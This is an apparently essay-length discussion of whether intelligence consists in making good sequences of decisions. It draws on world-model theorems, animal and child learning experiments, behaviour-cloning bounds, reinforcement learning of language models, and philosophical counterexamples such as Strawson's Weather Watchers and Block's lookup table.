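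The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without an explicit representation of it. "General agents contain world models" (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must learn a world model, at least in the sense that their policies contain the information in one.

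They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the whole state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal and acts on it. A goal may consist of several steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, and then returning to the charger, or it may allow a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n.

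The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Someone who can see what the agent does when given different goals can then work out the environment's transition probabilities. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

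For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 501. The more steps the agent can handle, the more accurately its behaviour reveals how its environment works.

The proof works by offering the agent carefully chosen alternatives. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 70% of the time. We let it choose whether to aim for the door to open at most r times in its next ten pushes, or more than r times. If r is 6, a good agent will choose "more than 6", which has a 65% chance. If r is 7, it will choose "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. We can infer from this switch that the door opens on roughly seven pushes in ten, even if we have never seen the door. An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different value of r, so the error depends on δ.

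For goals that the agent must achieve in a single step, however, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent's behaviour puts no useful limit on any transition probability. To reach a given state in one step, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to get there, but not how likely that action is to work.

They also tested the method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. With more training data, the agents could handle goals with more steps, and the average error in the recovered model fell roughly as the theorem predicts. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The method may therefore work in more cases than the proof guarantees, but a test in one small environment isn't enough to determine how many more.

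Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part. An agent that acts partly at random must still learn about its environment, although the model we can recover from it is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

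The theorem shows that the policy holds enough information to reconstruct a model, which is what "contain" means in both titles. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show that the agent uses such a model to plan. Their result is still stronger than the older "good regulator" theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby's theorem would count a policy as a model even if it chose the same action in every state.

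### Does the theorem apply to sea squirts?

The theorem doesn't apply to a settling larva. Once the larva has attached itself, it can't return to swimming, so some states can't be reached from others. The larva also can't accept new goals. An adult can open and close its siphons repeatedly, but it has only a narrow range of goals. The theorem therefore leaves open whether sea squirts have or need world models.

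We can infer much less from behaviour that serves a single goal, as the larva's calculation shows. Suppose we knew what the sites were worth and that the larva could make three visits. We then saw it accept only the best site on the first visit, a fair one or better on the second, and any site on the third. This policy is best if the chance of surviving between visits is from about 0.77 to 0.88, so the larva's behaviour roughly reflects how dangerous the water is. But natural selection could have produced that behaviour by eliminating larvae with worse rules, without anything in the larva's brain having to represent the danger.

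An agent can make a good sequence of decisions without knowing how its environment works. The larva's sequence is short and always has the same goal, and two or three inherited rules are enough. The theorem applies to agents that can pursue many different goals over many steps. Anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to make good sequences of decisions has to say whether the larva's three-visit search counts as intelligent, or whether intelligence also requires a wide range of goals.

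Richens and colleagues suggest that their result might also help explain how advanced mental abilities evolved. An animal that had to succeed at many navigation tasks on the first attempt, perhaps because failure meant death, would need a world model, which could then support abilities such as reasoning about causes. This is possible, but the theorem shows only what such an animal would have to know. It doesn't account for the resources neurons use, so it can't show when natural selection would favour an animal with many goals over one with a few simple rules.

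### From the calculations to real brains

The formulas for the value of information can show that information is well worth having, but not that an animal needs a brain to use it. Sponge larvae, for example, have no neurons, yet they steer by light and sense the chemistry of a surface. Showing that an animal needs a brain takes a separate argument, which might involve speed, body size and the need to coordinate muscle. None of these appears in the formulas.

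We also can't easily tell from an animal's behaviour what it gains or loses. A sea squirt that always opens its siphon might be ignoring a useful warning, or it might be doing the best it can in a place where danger is rare or does little harm. We can make almost any behaviour look optimal if we choose the rewards freely enough, so a calculation is a real test only if someone measures the gains and losses independently.

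Expected offspring is also only an approximation to what natural selection favours. If a bad year kills most of a family line at once, a cautious policy can leave more descendants in the long run than a risky one that produces more offspring on average. Selection can act only on the variations that arise, so an animal may keep a brain that does it more harm than good, or lack one that would benefit it overall.

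To find out what an adult sea squirt's brain is worth, researchers could remove the ganglion from some animals, return them to the sea and compare their survival and offspring with those of animals that had a similar operation but kept theirs. They would also need to know how much energy the ganglion uses. The difference would still include more than the value of information, because the nervous system also releases a peptide that makes eggs grow. An animal without its ganglion could therefore have fewer offspring even if it never had another choice to make.

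## Experiments on learning by acting and learning by watching

A sea squirt larva can inherit all the rules it needs for choosing where to settle. Animals with longer and more varied lives have to learn many of their skills. If brains exist to guide action, we might expect these animals to learn by acting. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested this by comparing learners that act with learners that only watch.

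An agent might need to act to learn something, to use what it has learned, or to show others that it has learned it. It may need to act for one of these purposes but not the others. For example, a chess player can learn an opening from a book and use it to follow someone else's game in her head, but nobody else will know she has learned it until she moves a piece or says something.

### The kitten carousel

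The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1963. Of their ten pairs of kittens, eight lived in the dark until they were 8 to 12 weeks old, and the other two spent some time in the light in holders that stopped them from walking. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten walked around in a harness, and its movements drove a small gondola that carried its partner through the same turns and distances. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only one changed what it saw by walking.

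Held and Hein lowered each kitten towards a surface to see whether it put out its paws, and moved an object towards its face to see whether it blinked. They also placed it on a visual cliff, a bridge with a shallow drop on one side and what looks like a deep drop, covered by glass, on the other. The walking kittens passed all three tests and stepped down on the shallow side in all 12 trials. Their partners did not put out their paws or blink, and chose the deep side about half the time.

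The walking kittens needed an average of about 30 hours in the drum to pass the paw test. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) gives the exposure as eight weeks, far longer than Held and Hein's own figures. The carried kittens were not blind, since their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects. They too passed the tests after 48 hours running free in a lit room.

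Held also studied human adults wearing prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. People who walked around in the prisms learned to correct for the shift, while people pushed in a wheelchair by an experimenter did not. In a follow-up, people who controlled the wheelchair themselves didn't learn to correct for it either, so deciding where to go was not enough. People apparently had to practise the movement that the prisms had disrupted.

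### What the carried kittens had failed to learn

The carried kittens may have been able to see depth. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* (Froese and Ortiz-Garin, 2020) discusses the objection that these kittens had the same visual experience as their partners but had never had the chance to connect it with commands to their legs. All three of Held and Hein's tests required a movement in response to sight, so a kitten that could see the drop but didn't know how to respond would also have failed. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a failure to learn about depth from a failure to use or show that knowledge.

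Fear or a general reluctance to move could also explain a failure on the cliff. Held, Hein and a colleague tested this by covering one eye at a time, so that a kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while the apparatus carried it. The kitten later passed the tests with the eye it had used while walking and failed them with the other. Neither fear nor weak legs can explain the difference, since both eyes belonged to the same animal.

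Attention is harder to rule out, because a kitten may look more carefully when it is walking. Richard Walk and colleagues later raised kittens that could not walk but had something to attend to. Some watched toy cars racing on a track, and others could drive their own cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups avoided the deep side of the cliff, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to interest them did not. Walking is therefore not necessary for learning to avoid a drop. But these kittens still moved their heads and eyes, and Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that the kittens could have learned from how each movement changed what they saw. Hein later investigated whether kittens need eye movements to learn any visually guided movement.

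Attempts to replicate the human experiments have also had mixed results. Bermejo and colleagues cite several in which people adapted just as well when someone else moved them as when they moved themselves, and some in which people adapted without moving at all. By the 1970s, most researchers had concluded that moving oneself helps but isn't essential.

More recent work on mice suggests that the brain needs experience of the animal's own movements for some purposes. In *Visuomotor coupling shapes a sensorimotor circuit in mouse Cortex*, Attinger (2017) describes raising mice in virtual reality, where the display either followed their movements or was unrelated to them. Neurons in the visual cortex normally respond strongly when the scene doesn't match the animal's movements. According to *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, mice raised without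 the normal connection between movement and vision lacked this response until they first experienced that connection. Froese and Ortiz-Garin object that the mice had lost more than control, because although they still moved, their movements had no regular visual effects and so gave them nothing consistent to learn.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to avoid this problem with 35 pairs of adults. Each pair sat blindfolded on opposite sides of a box, holding two sensors fixed to the same sliding bar. The sensors vibrated according to their distance from an object above. One person moved the bar and the other let it move their hand, so both felt the same movements and vibrations. Over 60 trials, they had to say which of two objects, 5 cm and 8 cm wide, was wider. The researchers found no evidence that the people who controlled the bar did better.

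Several participants said afterwards that they had used strategies that didn't involve perceiving space, so the task may not have tested what the researchers wanted. The participants were also adults who already knew how objects feel, and they received no feedback. At best, the experiment shows that people who have already trained a sense can use it without controlling the movement, but not whether they could have acquired it that way.

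### Children who have never walked

Babies who can crawl tend to be better at finding hidden objects. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reviews experiments in which a researcher repeatedly hides a toy in one place and then hides it in another. At eight and a half months, babies who crawled or had used a baby-walker were better at looking in the new place than babies of the same age who had done neither. This could mean that moving around teaches babies about space, or that some babies develop faster in both respects.

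Children with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), an inherited disease that destroys motor neurons in the spinal cord, provide a stronger test. Those with type 2 can sit but never crawl or walk. Rivière's laboratory ran three studies of such children, aged about two to three, none of whom had even driven a powered wheelchair. In the first, 12 children watched a researcher hide an object under one of several cups on a tray, which was then rotated half a circle. The children found the object as often as healthy children of the same age. In the second, 14 children had to keep track of an object as it moved out of sight between three places, and they did better than 14 healthy children. In the third, 12 French-speaking children understood words for spatial relations as well as healthy children and were better at using them, especially "in front of" and "behind".

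The first result is weak because a study with only 12 children in a group can easily miss a moderate difference. The other two are more convincing because the children with SMA did better than the comparison group. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière conclude that children don't need to move around independently to develop these skills. They suggest that children who can't move around may pay closer attention to what they see, or learn about space by talking to adults. They caution that these children's brains may develop differently, so healthy children might still rely on moving.

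These children could still reach for a cup, and they were good at getting adults to fetch and move things for them. A child who says "the ball behind the chair" and sees her father bring the right ball has acted on the world and learned from the result. The studies are evidence against the idea that a child must move around to learn about space, but they don't show what a child could learn without controlling anything.

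Type 1 SMA is more severe. Without treatment, children never sit unsupported, and many can't speak clearly. *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children* (Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the records of 22 untreated children aged 3 to 11. Children taking these tests usually point to the right picture, but here an examiner pointed to each picture in turn, and the child signalled yes or no with an eyebrow, an eye movement or a sound. On Raven's matrices, which ask for the missing piece of a pattern, the children's median IQ was 120, and none scored below 100. The 13 who completed a grammar test had a median score at the 50th percentile for their age. IQ had almost no relation to how well a child could move.

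The children needed some way of signalling to *show* what they could do, but a very small movement was enough. A test that required pointing would have badly underestimated them. The result is weaker evidence about learning, because the study had no control group and included only children who could reliably signal yes and no. Also, 15 of the 22 used powered wheelchairs, so most had some experience of controlling their own travel. An examiner who knows the answers can also reveal them unintentionally.

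Larger studies and reviews give less uniform results. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* describes a 2002 study by von Gontard and colleagues, in which 96 children and adolescents with SMA had normal intelligence. But 128 of the original 261 patients had died, most of them with type 1, so the most severely affected were largely missing. *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and found that general intelligence is mostly normal in types 2 and 3, while results in type 1 vary widely. In one study, 12 untreated children with type 1 answered by looking at a screen that tracked their eyes. They matched fewer pairs of pictures correctly than healthy children and took longer. In another, 11 of 20 treated children scored below the normal range.

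The low scores might come from a lack of movement or from the disease itself, because children with SMA lack a protein that cells use throughout the body, including the brain. In *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026) tested 32 treated children with type 1 between 18 and 30 months old. Cognitive scores rose with hand skill (a correlation of 0.65) but had no statistically significant relation to overall movement. Perhaps handling objects teaches children more than moving around does. But the disease could also impair both hand skill and cognition by affecting the brain, and tests for toddlers often require them to handle toys, in which case clumsy hands would lower the cognitive score directly.

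Giving children more control over their movement is a better test than measuring how much they already have. Gnazzo and colleagues include one study in which 32 young children with type 1 trained with powered mobility devices. Their social and cognitive scores improved gradually, and the improvement became meaningful after 8 to 16 weeks. Toddlers change a good deal in four months anyway, so the important comparison is with similar children who wait for their devices.

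### Why copying an expert can fail

Learning by watching is easier to isolate in machines, because programmers can control exactly what a machine has experienced. In *behaviour cloning*, a program learns from records of an expert to predict what the expert would do in each situation. Suppose a program trained this way on recordings of a careful driver makes a small error and drifts towards the kerb. The careful driver never got that close, so the recordings contain no example of how to steer back. The program is now more likely to make another error, which may take it further from anything in the recordings.

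Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how costly this can be. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the average rate at which the copy chooses a different action from the expert in situations that the expert encounters. Each step costs between 0, if it goes perfectly, and 1, if it goes as badly as possible. Then:

expected extra cost of the copy ≤ εT²

The argument has three steps.

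1. The chance that the copy makes at least one mistake during the task is at most εT.
2. After its first mistake, the copy may be in an unfamiliar situation. We know nothing about its error rate there, so all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T, could go wrong.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT × T.

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100 mistakes. This adds no information, because a task of 100 steps can't have more than 100 mistakes. The bound is also a worst case. If the copy had a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step and never recovered, about 37 of the 100 steps would go wrong on average, compared with one if it always recovered at once.

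Interactive correction gives the learner the examples it lacks. The program drives, and the expert says at each point what she would have done. When the program drifts towards the kerb, her corrections teach it how to steer back. The bound becomes roughly uεT, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 1, the bound for the same task is 1 instead of 100. If one mistake can add as much to the total cost as five bad steps, the bound is 5. But ε now refers to errors in the situations the learner gets itself into, and an error rate of 1% may be harder to achieve there than on the expert's usual route.

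Acting helps here because it reveals which situations the learner will face. The learner doesn't need rewards or a goal of its own, since the expert supplies the right answers.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that a learner that only watches an expert loses less reward than people had thought. They ask how many complete demonstrations the learner needs, and measure its error over whole demonstrations instead of single steps. If the learner uses the same rule at every step, and the expert's rule is among those it could learn, a longer demonstration gives it more evidence about that rule. The number of demonstrations it needs then doesn't have to grow with the length of the task, as long as the total reward available stays the same. If every step carries its own reward, the learner's loss compared with the expert grows in proportion to the number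 of steps, not to its square.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. Suppose the copy has a 1% chance of departing from the expert at least once in 100 steps. Even if every step after that goes wrong, the expected number of extra bad steps is at most 0.01 × 100 = 1. A 1% chance of error at each step is far worse, because the copy then makes an average of one mistake per 100 steps along the expert's route. Foster and colleagues identify conditions under which a learner can reach the lower error rate by watching alone.

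Those conditions don't always hold. If the driver slows down because she hears a siren, a program that has only a camera can't follow the same rule. More recordings won't fix this, but practice might teach the program to slow down whenever its view of the junction is unclear.

### Learning to experiment from records

There seems to be a limit to what anyone can learn about causes by watching. If a light always comes on when a fan does, the fan might switch on the light, or one switch might control both. An observer can find out which by turning the fan on by hand, but may never know from just a record of when the two were on.

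But a record of someone doing experiments also contains the strategy of changing one thing at a time and seeing what follows. Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a program could learn this strategy without trying it. They trained agents to imitate an expert that first experimented on a set of variables to find out which affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. The agents made no choices of their own during training. When later allowed to act, the agents discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the training records, and they could experiment on new combinations of variables.

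In a more complicated environment, explanations in ordinary language helped the agents generalise. Language models trained only to predict the next word could also apply a strategy for experimenting when given a few worked examples with explanations and reasoning.

By watching, these agents learned how to experiment, but they still had to act to use what they had learned, because the records didn't show how a new set of variables worked. The records also came from a good teacher and showed useful experiments from start to finish. Lampinen and colleagues stress that learning by acting can be much more effective, and they expect actively trained models to generally develop more robust strategies.

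### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

A language model first learns to predict the next word in human-written text, which is a form of behaviour cloning. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes its own answers or takes its own actions, and is rewarded for those that succeed. Comparing a model before and after this stage gives some idea of what learning by acting adds.

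The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that reinforcement learning alone raised one model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Writing a solution is a sequence of decisions, because each line affects what the model can write next, but nothing outside the model responds until the end. Software engineering is closer to action in the ordinary sense, because the model edits files, runs tests and reads the results. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to copy its own successful attempts, after which it solved 20% of the problems in a standard test. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 39%.

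A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned to do something new. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when allowed a large number of attempts. In these cases, practice seems to have made the models more reliable at using methods they had already learned from text, and made their attempts somewhat less varied.

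Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. So reinforcement learning may teach new methods if it continues long enough. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement is due to the length of training.

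DeepSeek also directly compared practice with watching, and found that a smaller model did better after watching a better problem-solver than after practising alone. After extensive reinforcement learning, the smaller model scored 47.0% on the AIME. A second copy, trained without reinforcement learning on about 800,000 examples prepared mostly with DeepSeek's larger model, scored 72.6%. The competition has only 30 problems a year, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the gap is large.

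The larger model had itself learned partly by reinforcement learning, however, so the examples passed on the results of its practice.

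## Defining intelligence by action, and the objections

Some researchers define intelligence by what a system achieves when it acts. DeepSeek judged its models in much the same way, by how many problems they solved, however they had learned to solve them. If these researchers are right, the sequence claim (that intelligence is the ability to make good sequences of decisions) is true by definition, and the sea squirt isn't needed as evidence. But a definition can still be bad if it excludes things that are plainly intelligent or includes things that plainly are not.

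### Reward in every possible environment

The most ambitious definition of this kind comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, and each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. The result, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

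The environments react to the agent, so its reward depends on its whole sequence of actions. The agent doesn't know at first which environment it is in, and it may have to give up some early reward to find out. A sea squirt larva would earn a low but nonzero score, because its three-visit search works well in one kind of environment and would do badly in nearly all the others.

Suppose there were only two environments. In one, the agent must find out which of two levers gives a reward. The shortest program that describes this environment is 3 bits long, so the environment has a weight of 1/8. The other is a maze with a 5-bit program and a weight of 1/32. (Real programs would be much longer.) A specialist collects all the reward from the levers but never gets out of the maze, while a generalist collects 70% of the possible reward in both.

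| | Levers (weight 1/8) | Maze (weight 1/32) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialist** | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| **Generalist** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.109 |

The specialist counts as more intelligent, although it fails completely in the maze. The generalist would need more than 80% of the reward in both environments to overtake it. With infinitely many environments, such a narrow specialist would probably lose, but the weights would still matter. They depend on the language in which we write the programs. If another language described the maze in 3 bits and the levers in 5, the specialist would score only 0.031 and the generalist would still score 0.109. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the full formula has the same problem. For any agent that a computer can run, we can choose a language that brings its score as close to the maximum as we like.

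Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification, though it places their definition among many that relate intelligence to performance in decision-making. The objection seems fair. A preference for simple explanations may help an agent predict, but it doesn't follow that success in simple environments should count for more when we compare agents.

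Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. In practice, we could only estimate the score from a sample of environments. Legg and Hutter had already proposed the measure in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* as an alternative to the Turing test and other tests based on imitation.

### Is reward enough?

We could measure intelligence without knowing how to produce it. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, including knowledge, learning and perception. One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger. It has to see nuts to find them, control its body to crack them, and remember where it buried them to eat in winter. It does not need separate goals for perception, movement and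 memory.

The hypothesis is hard to test because it concerns agents in rich environments. If an agent failed to develop some ability, a supporter could always say that its environment wasn't rich enough. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless. He complains that Silver and colleagues offer no specific evidence and repeatedly assert that reward is enough because the solutions we observe are consistent with that claim.

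The hypothesis can also be read as a claim about understanding intelligence or as a claim about producing it. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), the introduction to a conversation between Stephen Hanson and Richard Sutton, one of the paper's four authors, says the hypothesis is that maximising reward may be enough to *understand* intelligence. Seeing how memory helps a squirrel eat may well help us understand its memory, but it doesn't follow that a machine rewarded for avoiding hunger would develop a memory in any reasonable amount of time.

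*Scalar reward is not enough*, a published response, argues for separate rewards for separate objectives instead of a single number. An adult sea squirt, for example, has to balance food against danger. The earlier calculation of when it should open its siphons put both on one scale, which fixed in advance how much danger a given amount of food was worth. An agent that kept two scores could change that trade-off when it was hungry. But a single number can also take hunger into account, as it did in the two-tide example, so for an animal this may be a dispute about which description is more convenient. The objection is stronger for a machine that serves people, because their priorities conflict and change.

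### Does a language model have a goal?

Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has since used the idea of goals to argue against language models. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he calls having a goal "the essence of intelligence". He prefers the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.

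Sutton argues that predicting the next word is not a goal in this sense, because the model does not influence the words it predicts. Its training includes what a person said, but nothing that indicates what the right thing to say would be. For the same reason, he denies that language models have world models. He argues that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that they don't change when something unexpected happens.

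He is right that the first stage of training contains no sequence of decisions. The model's predictions don't affect what it sees next. If it predicts "dog" where the human author wrote "cat", the text still continues from "cat". Patel later argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation is just reinforcement learning with episodes one token (a word or part of a word) long. That may be a reasonable description of the method, but a one-step episode still contains no sequence of decisions, because there is no later action for the first to affect.

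Patel makes a stronger objection when he points out that developers now add reinforcement learning afterwards. He says a model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton accepts that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he compares mathematics to planning, where the consequences follow from assumptions, and says an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world from experience. Software engineering lies somewhere in between. An agent that runs a test on unfamiliar code often learns something it could not realistically have worked out beforehand.

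The theorem by Richens and colleagues also weakens Sutton's claim about world models, because it applies to any system that meets its conditions, even one that learned its policy from text. It is unclear whether any language model meets those conditions outside a small test environment.

The two men also disagree about how people learn. Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic, which has too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so the young have to imitate their elders. Sutton accepts the example but considers imitation a small addition to trial and error. He says that squirrels don't go to school, and that if we understood a squirrel we would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel wants to explain what lets humans go to the moon, and imitation may be what makes that possible, even if it is a small addition.

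Sutton's argument is stronger as a point about continual learning. A language model can use what happened earlier in a conversation, and Patel describes models that notice a mistaken approach to a problem and start again. But the network usually stays the same after training, so the model doesn't carry the lesson over to its next task. This is a limitation, but it doesn't show that the model lacks goals, since people with severe amnesia can still pursue goals.

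In his later podcast, Patel compares human text to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but were not a dead end for civilisation. He still expects the systems that eventually succeed language models to follow Sutton's vision. Sutton has since founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton now says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. That is milder than Patel's 2025 summary of Sutton's position, which was that they are "a dead end".

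### Skill and the speed of learning it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, rather than how well a system performs. He calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence". Suppose two people start with the same knowledge and become equally good at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000. Chollet would call the first more intelligent, at least for tasks like chess.

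A fair comparison has to allow for priors (what the system knew at the start), experience (how much it has practised) and how much the new tasks differ from the practised ones. Otherwise, Chollet argues, a developer can use unlimited data or built-in knowledge to produce a highly skilled system that may still be unable to generalise. By this standard, a sea squirt larva that settled perfectly by inherited rules would show hardly any intelligence, because nearly all its skill comes from priors. Legg and Hutter's formula would assign the larva some intelligence for the same behaviour.

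The definition excludes some abilities that people commonly call intelligent. A sixty-year-old surgeon may learn new techniques more slowly than she did at twenty but make much better decisions in an operation. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

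Chollet's own tests, the ARC-AGI benchmarks, are tasks that most people find easy but that are hard to solve by memorisation or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that this approach may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. It adds that Chollet's definition does not require a system to set its own goals.

Acquiring a skill efficiently doesn't require a sequence of decisions. A program that learned to recognise a new species of bird from two photographs would be acquiring a skill very efficiently, even if each photograph was a separate problem. Someone who thinks intelligence exists to guide sequences of decisions could call the learning itself a sequence, but that is convincing only if the learner chooses what to look at next.

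### Minds that cannot act

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagines creatures called the Weather Watchers. They live rooted to the ground, like the sea squirt in the popular story, but they still have sensations, thoughts and desires. They take a deep interest in the local weather and can hope for rain. They have no muscles or any other way to affect anything outside themselves, and they are not even disposed to behave in any way.

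Strawson argues against the theory that to want something is to be disposed to act to get it. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the example refutes this theory, but finds little argument for Strawson's alternative, which ties wanting more closely to pleasant and unpleasant experience.

The example also counts against defining intelligence by results in the world. If one Weather Watcher could forecast tomorrow's rain much better than its neighbours, we would naturally call it more intelligent. But none of them can act to earn a reward, so they would all get the same score under Legg and Hutter's formula.

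The Weather Watchers don't count against the evolutionary claims, however. Natural selection would not favor a brain that uses energy but can't influence what an animal does, so we should not expect to find such creatures.

Locked-in syndrome is a real condition that comes close to Strawson's example. It usually follows a brainstem stroke that cuts the pathways from the brain to most of the muscles. The person stays awake and can think, but may be able to move only their eyes and eyelids. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby wrote *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997) in this condition, by blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted.

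Bauby's stroke left him almost unable to move, but he could still compose a book, so intelligence isn't the same as skill in movement. His book is consistent with the claim that intelligence exists to guide sequences of decisions, because he chose every letter and each choice affected what he could write next. He had also lived and acted normally for decades before the stroke, so his case doesn't show that a mind could develop without action.

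Some people lose even the ability to move their eyes. Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2022 that one such man, who had motor neurone disease, learned to spell sentences at about one letter a minute by changing the activity of neurons near electrodes in his brain. Before he had the electrodes, he could make no visible choices, yet nobody would say that the surgery made him intelligent.

### Mental acts and what someone would do

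A supporter of the sequence claim can reply that thinking is also a kind of action, so Weather Watchers make sequences of decisions without moving. One might choose to compare today's clouds with yesterday's, notice a difference and then try to recall when it last saw a similar one. Each choice affects what it can think next, and some Weather Watchers would choose better than others.

This saves the claim as long as mental acts are real choices. If every thought counts as an act, then anything that thinks makes sequences of decisions, and the claim means only that intelligent beings think. Strawson later argued, in "Mental Ballistics" (2003), that very little thinking is action, because we can set our minds to a problem but the ideas then come to us. If he is right, a Weather Watcher whose excellent forecasts just occurred to it would be a counterexample even to this version of the claim.

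If silent thought counts as action, as this reply claims, intelligence no longer has any special connection with movement, and the sea squirt no longer supports the argument. Legg and Hutter's definition would also need to reward good thinking, not just good results, and it isn't obvious who would set that reward.

Another reply is to define intelligence by what a system *would* do if it could act. This works well for the man with the electrodes. The surgeons gave a new output to the same brain that had been doing the thinking, and he then did what the definition predicts.

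The Weather Watchers are harder to include, because they have no motor system to connect. We would have to add muscles, the nerves to control them and perhaps years of learning to use them, and by then we might be describing a different creature. A rock would play good chess if it had a grandmaster's brain, but that doesn't make the rock intelligent. Milligan discusses the same problem with desire in *Whimsical Desires*. We can always say that a person with a desire would bring about what they want if they were able to, as long as we are loose enough about the conditions in which they would act.

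So we should change only the system's outputs, without altering whatever does the thinking. Even then, the reply may have the explanation backwards. The man could spell sentences as soon as he had learned to use the electrodes because he was already intelligent. His choices were excellent evidence of his intelligence, but it may not have consisted of them.

Owens (2014) defends a broader theory, in which mental states are dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. The Weather Watchers would then have mental states because of how they would think if the wind changed. This is plausible as a theory of mind, but it doesn't help to define intelligence by action, since a being could have mental states with only a disposition to think.

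### Good behaviour from a lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block gave the opposite kind of counterexample in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation for a fixed time, say an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and gives the next line. The judge can't tell the machine from an intelligent person, but Block concluded that it has no more intelligence than a toaster because it only looks up its replies.

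Block's machine has a very good policy for a sequential decision problem, since each reply suits what came before and affects what the judge says next. If Block is right, good sequences of decisions are not enough for intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't exclude such machines either. If each step allows only a finite number of observations and actions, a large enough lookup table could get as close as we like to the best possible agent's score.

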